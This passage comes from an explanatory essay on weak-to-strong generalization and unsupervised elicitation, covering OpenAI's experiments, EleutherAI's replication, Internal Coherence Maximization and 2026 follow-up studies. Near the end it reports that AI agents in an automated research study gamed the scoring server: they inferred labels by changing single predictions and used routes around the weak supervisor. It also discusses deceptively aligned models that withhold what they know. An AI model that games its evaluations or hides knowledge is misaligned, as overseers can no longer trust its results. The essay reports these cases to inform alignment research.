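|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students recovered around half the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require a model to have seen the answers in training. However, the safety of a million lines of code may be much less apparent from reading code than a dog is from an unlabeled picture.

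The experiments also left out much of what models do. Apart from chess, nearly all the tasks were classification tasks, and the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Burns called this a simplification that the team wanted to remove later.

### The rules of method and the plan behind them

An appendix to the paper offers advice on studying a problem that does not exist yet. It recommends that researchers make their experiments more like the future problem and list the differences that remain. They should also write down the assumptions behind a result and vary them to see whether the result still holds, as the team did by changing the pattern of errors.

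Burns and his co-authors advised against techniques that will probably stop working on superhuman models. They therefore preferred finetuning to prompting, because finetuning can encourage a model to output what it knows regardless of how it learned it. They also thought real progress should sometimes be useful today. For instance, if GPT-3-level supervision could teach GPT-4 to follow instructions, alignment would already be cheaper. But they considered it a common mistake in experimental alignment research to prioritize present usefulness over resemblance to the future problem. They also wanted researchers to recheck old findings as models change.

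The team intended weak-to-strong training as one part of a larger plan, in which OpenAI would first align a model capable of doing alignment research, then use it to work out how to align much smarter systems. The researchers listed the assumptions behind this plan and said they did not think all of them were necessarily valid.

The most important assumption is that base models, which have only been through pretraining, are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model has long-term goals of its own and behaves well to protect them. The researchers expected a base model to be highly intelligent but have no such goals, so they could safely draw out its abilities and use them to build an aligned system. If that is wrong, the strong model may know the right answer and have a reason to withhold it. None of the experiments tested a model like that.

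Leike later argued that solving elicitation, getting a model to use everything it knows, would also help a lot with solving deception. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor using its full abilities should catch a model of similar size. This is a good argument for better monitors, but it only works if the monitor is not itself deceptive, so the original assumption remains.

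The plan also assumes that the model has a natural concept, such as honesty, that matches what people would endorse if they understood everything it does. Either that concept must hold up when engineers train another model against it, or they must need to use it only lightly. Progress toward superintelligence would also have to be gradual enough for somewhat superhuman models to help, and those models would have to be good enough to finish the alignment work. The team suggested, as an example, that the gap to cross might be at most a factor of 10,000 in effective computing power. They also assumed that nobody would have to settle the philosophy of human values first.

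### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI's main results came from private models, but the company released code for similar experiments. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, repeated the basic experiment with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising Llama 3 8B, which is 16 times larger. On four of their 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

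Their attempts to improve on this mostly failed. In one, they had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, reasoning that the copy could do no worse than the first student. Two rounds brought no consistent gain. They also used simple probes on Llama's activations to find suspicious labels and dropped or replaced them, but the results were poor on many datasets.

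The confidence loss was the only change that showed signs of helping. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). This hardly contradicts OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimated that the two models were in a size range where OpenAI had also found little effect. OpenAI's large gains had come from much wider gaps in size between the weak and strong models.

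EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already draw out nearly everything the strong model knew about these tasks. The researchers were more troubled by how much the results varied between datasets. They concluded that someone supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set", with labels more reliable than unaided human judgment, to know whether weak supervision was working well on the task at hand.

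When the listener at his December 2023 talk raised the same problem, Burns hoped to rely on signs that need no labels, such as whether very different generalisations fit the supervision. The paper adds that the right generalisation should be consistent across related questions and natural to the model, so that eliciting it takes little change to the model. These signs could rule out some bad generalisations, but a student that had learned to imitate its supervisor perfectly might show them too. By February 2024 Burns was also suggesting that scalable oversight could validate the results, which would bring back methods such as debate to check the student.

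## Training without human labels, and later tests of the argument (2025 to 2026)

Burns's next project did without a weak supervisor, which passes its mistakes on to the student. He joined Anthropic in December 2024 and, with fourteen coauthors, wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a model labels its own training data, as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

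ICM departs from Burns's 2022 rule against using a model's own text output, because it relies on the model's next-word predictions. The researchers mostly used pretrained models that had not been trained on human ratings, but even these had learned to predict human-written text.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Suppose the task is to mark each claim in a list as true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels, $D$, with the highest score:

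$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is mutual predictability. To compute it, the researchers hide one label, show the model every other claim with its label, and record the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the results. The total is high when all the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. The constant $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

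The paper gives a small example with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. $I(D)$ counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

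| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The first set of labels scores highest because it fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless". Without the penalty for contradictions, the last set would score highest, because a model will readily predict a fourth "True" after three.

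Nobody can score every possible labelling of thousands of claims, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight claims labelled at random and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may or may not already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of all the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
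4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test on TruthfulQA, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

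### Results with ICM

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM found. They compared these models with models trained on external labels, models trained on labels from GPT-4o, and a CCS probe.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this mathematics solution right?) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true?) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
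| Alpaca (which reply is better?) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct except on Alpaca, where each came from a single annotator. ICM performed within about a point of the correct labels and better than the single-annotator labels. The researchers thought this looked too good to be true, so they ran the method again on files with the labels removed, and one co-author replicated the findings on another model with different code. They also tested labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these worked less well. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

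The gender task bears most directly on Burns's argument, because the models are better at it than people. The task is to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators were correct about 60 percent of the time. ICM reached about 80 percent, the same accuracy as with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels left much of its ability unused.

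In the largest test, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The unsupervised assistant was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from another production reward model, which presumably also depends partly on human ratings, so the test can measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard but not whether either assistant exceeded it.

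### Values that a model does not find salient

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

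ICM can therefore draw out only concepts that are already salient to the model. A liking for the sun is easy to handle, since someone can state it in the prompt. Values that nobody has managed to put into words are harder, as are values that the model understands a little differently from the people who hold them. When the model's understanding differs, ICM might produce confident, coherent labels for the wrong concept, and a high score would not reveal the mistake. The researchers accept that people would still have to write down the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended, perhaps with scalable oversight.

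Some human values do seem to be salient. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On everyday morality, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and from 67 to 96 percent with Mistral 7B. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it rose only from 52 to 60 percent with Llama and from 49 to 60 percent with Mistral. The answers counted as correct are the majority views of English-speaking crowdworkers in three countries. High accuracy therefore means that the models represent those people's opinions well, but it does not show what ICM would do where thoughtful people disagree with the majority.

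### Simpler methods and harder datasets

ICM succeeded partly because its tests were easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried several of its components without the mutual predictability score. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label brought it within a point of prompting with correct labels. Fine-tuning on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as using correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K.

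That shortcut did not work on TruthfulQA, but ICM's consistency rule leaked label information there by linking answers that shared the same true label. If several wrong answers to a question are linked and one is obviously false, the rule marks the others false too, whether or not the model could have labeled them correctly on its own. Shrivastava and colleagues think this leak may explain some of the reported accuracy.

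They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the method had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65 percent and then fell to 60. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels. OpenAI had the same difficulty with weak-to-strong training. The simple methods also stopped improving when the researchers gave them over ten times more data, while training on correct labels gained about ten points. They did not test whether ICM has the same limit.

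Canavan and colleagues, whose results on distracting opinions also count against CCS, replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and feeds a model's guesses back to it as examples. The substitute's labels also tracked political leaning instead of the intended feature, although it was the only method that could identify sexually explicit comments without tracking toxicity instead. Mutual predictability was supposed to solve the problem that many features satisfy simple logic. But labels that follow a character's opinion or a speaker's party are also mutually predictable, so there is little reason to expect the score to favour truth when another feature is more prominent.

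Another of their tests used computer commands, some of them malicious. Real logs contain mostly safe commands, so the researchers made the training data 99 or 100 percent safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. No label-free method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with correct labels on an easy, unrelated task (statements about which of two numbers is larger) reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. The team did not test ICM itself or weak-to-strong training.

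### When weak supervision works

Several papers from 2026 try to explain these successes and failures mathematically. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that debate, ICM and related methods all search for coherent answers. They define coherence as the log of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others.

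Favouring coherent answers provably works best, as measured by guaranteed minimum accuracy, when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. The proof assumes that the learner has some correct labels, and the explanation of when the method works without any is a conjecture. The condition is also hardest to meet where Burns wanted to apply such methods, because a model pretrained on human text may approximate superhuman answers badly even if it approximates human ones well.

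Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea that weak labels bring out abilities a model learned in pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model during its pretraining and 317 of another, and trained each snapshot on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter model. The earliest snapshots did worse than the smaller model that supervised them. Later ones outperformed it, though the gains eventually levelled off. Burns's account predicts this pattern, and a model that only averaged out its supervisor's random errors would not need so much pretraining.

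Model snapshots from which a linear probe could predict the correct answer also performed better as students. This correlation is less surprising given that the team trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model.

Their theory treats the right answer as a direction in space. As training continues, the bound on the student's squared distance from that direction approaches

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

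Here $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ measures random noise, $\mu$ measures how strongly the student is pulled towards the correct answer, and $\phi$ is an upper limit on the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but don't change the second. OpenAI's student models likewise performed well despite random errors but badly when the errors followed a pattern.

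Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for a small two-layer network. Pretraining gives the student a rough estimate of the right direction, and the weak labels are enough to find it. The student also keeps its other skills, which ordinary fine-tuning can damage. But the proof requires a weak model that is already close to right, and it guarantees only that the student's error falls to the level of the weak model's. It therefore explains how weak labels can draw out knowledge efficiently, but explains less about how a student overcomes bad labels. The experiments used only synthetic data.

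Other researchers have moved beyond yes-or-no labels. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, found that student models outperformed their supervisors on all three kinds of task. In the preprint of that study, titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), the smallest GPT-2 model supervised the next size up on the safety and legal tasks. The study therefore offers evidence about new subjects but very little about wide gaps in ability.

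*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a stronger model to learn from a weaker one that had improved at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student began at 56.7 percent on a 2024 contest, and the improved teacher scored 51.3 percent. Training the student to copy the teacher lowered its accuracy to about 50 percent. Rewarding it instead for whatever reinforcement learning had made the teacher more likely to write raised its accuracy to 63.1 percent. The original rewards came from checked answers, however, so the experiment bears on how to pass supervision from a weaker model to a stronger one, but not on where to find supervision when nobody can check the answers.

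One result may help researchers tell whether weak supervision has worked. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), including Burns's former co-author Izmailov, trained models to reason using few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that the models generated themselves. Models that reached their maximum training reward quickly had memorised, while in models that generalised, training reward and real performance rose together for a long time. Researchers can track training reward without an answer key, so its slow rise is the kind of sign Burns hoped for in 2023, though it does not prove that the model is learning the right thing.

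### AI agents working on the weak-to-strong problem

Because the performance gap recovered (PGR) is a single number, a computer can score attempts to improve it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this automatic scoring to assign the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran experiments in separate sandboxes, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

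Each agent had started from a different vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined Burns's two approaches. It used CCS to find a truth direction in the strong model and the weak labels to decide which end of that direction meant "true", the one bit of information that CCS cannot supply. It then trained the student mostly on examples where CCS and the weak labels agreed. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that reversed when the two options were swapped.

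The methods are less general than the headline number suggests. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning against the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new datasets the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method used in that trial the most effective, but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale.

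The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The study supports Burns's claim that people can make fast, measurable progress using an analogous setup. It also makes his unsolved problem more pressing. The researchers could detect cheating on small, familiar tasks, and the agents had known answers to optimize towards. A human supervising a superhuman model would have neither advantage.

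### Superhuman skills with checkable answers

In 2023 Burns had models stand in for humans because no superhuman model existed to supervise. Models now surpass experts on some tasks, including some in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

This makes a more direct experiment possible, though that is an inference and none of these papers proposes it. Mathematicians could judge a strong model's attempted proofs under a time limit, without a proof checker. Researchers would train the model on those judgements, mistakes included, and use the checker only to score the result. They could run ICM on the same proofs and compare. The supervisors' errors would then be human errors, which a strong model may be good at imitating. For problems that were open until recently, the pretraining text would contain no answers to recall. The experiment would therefore address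 the two disanalogies that most worried Burns and his co-authors. The gender task is a modest precedent, since it compared human labels with those of a more skilled model and scored both against known answers.

Burns appears to have said nothing publicly about how such models affect his argument, or about the argument in general since his talks at OpenAI. He headed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for four days in April 2026.

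Even a clear success in mathematics would leave open the case he began with, which is how to tell whether a million lines of code do what the user wanted. A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its axioms, and a model that recognises correct proofs may not represent what people want as clearly.
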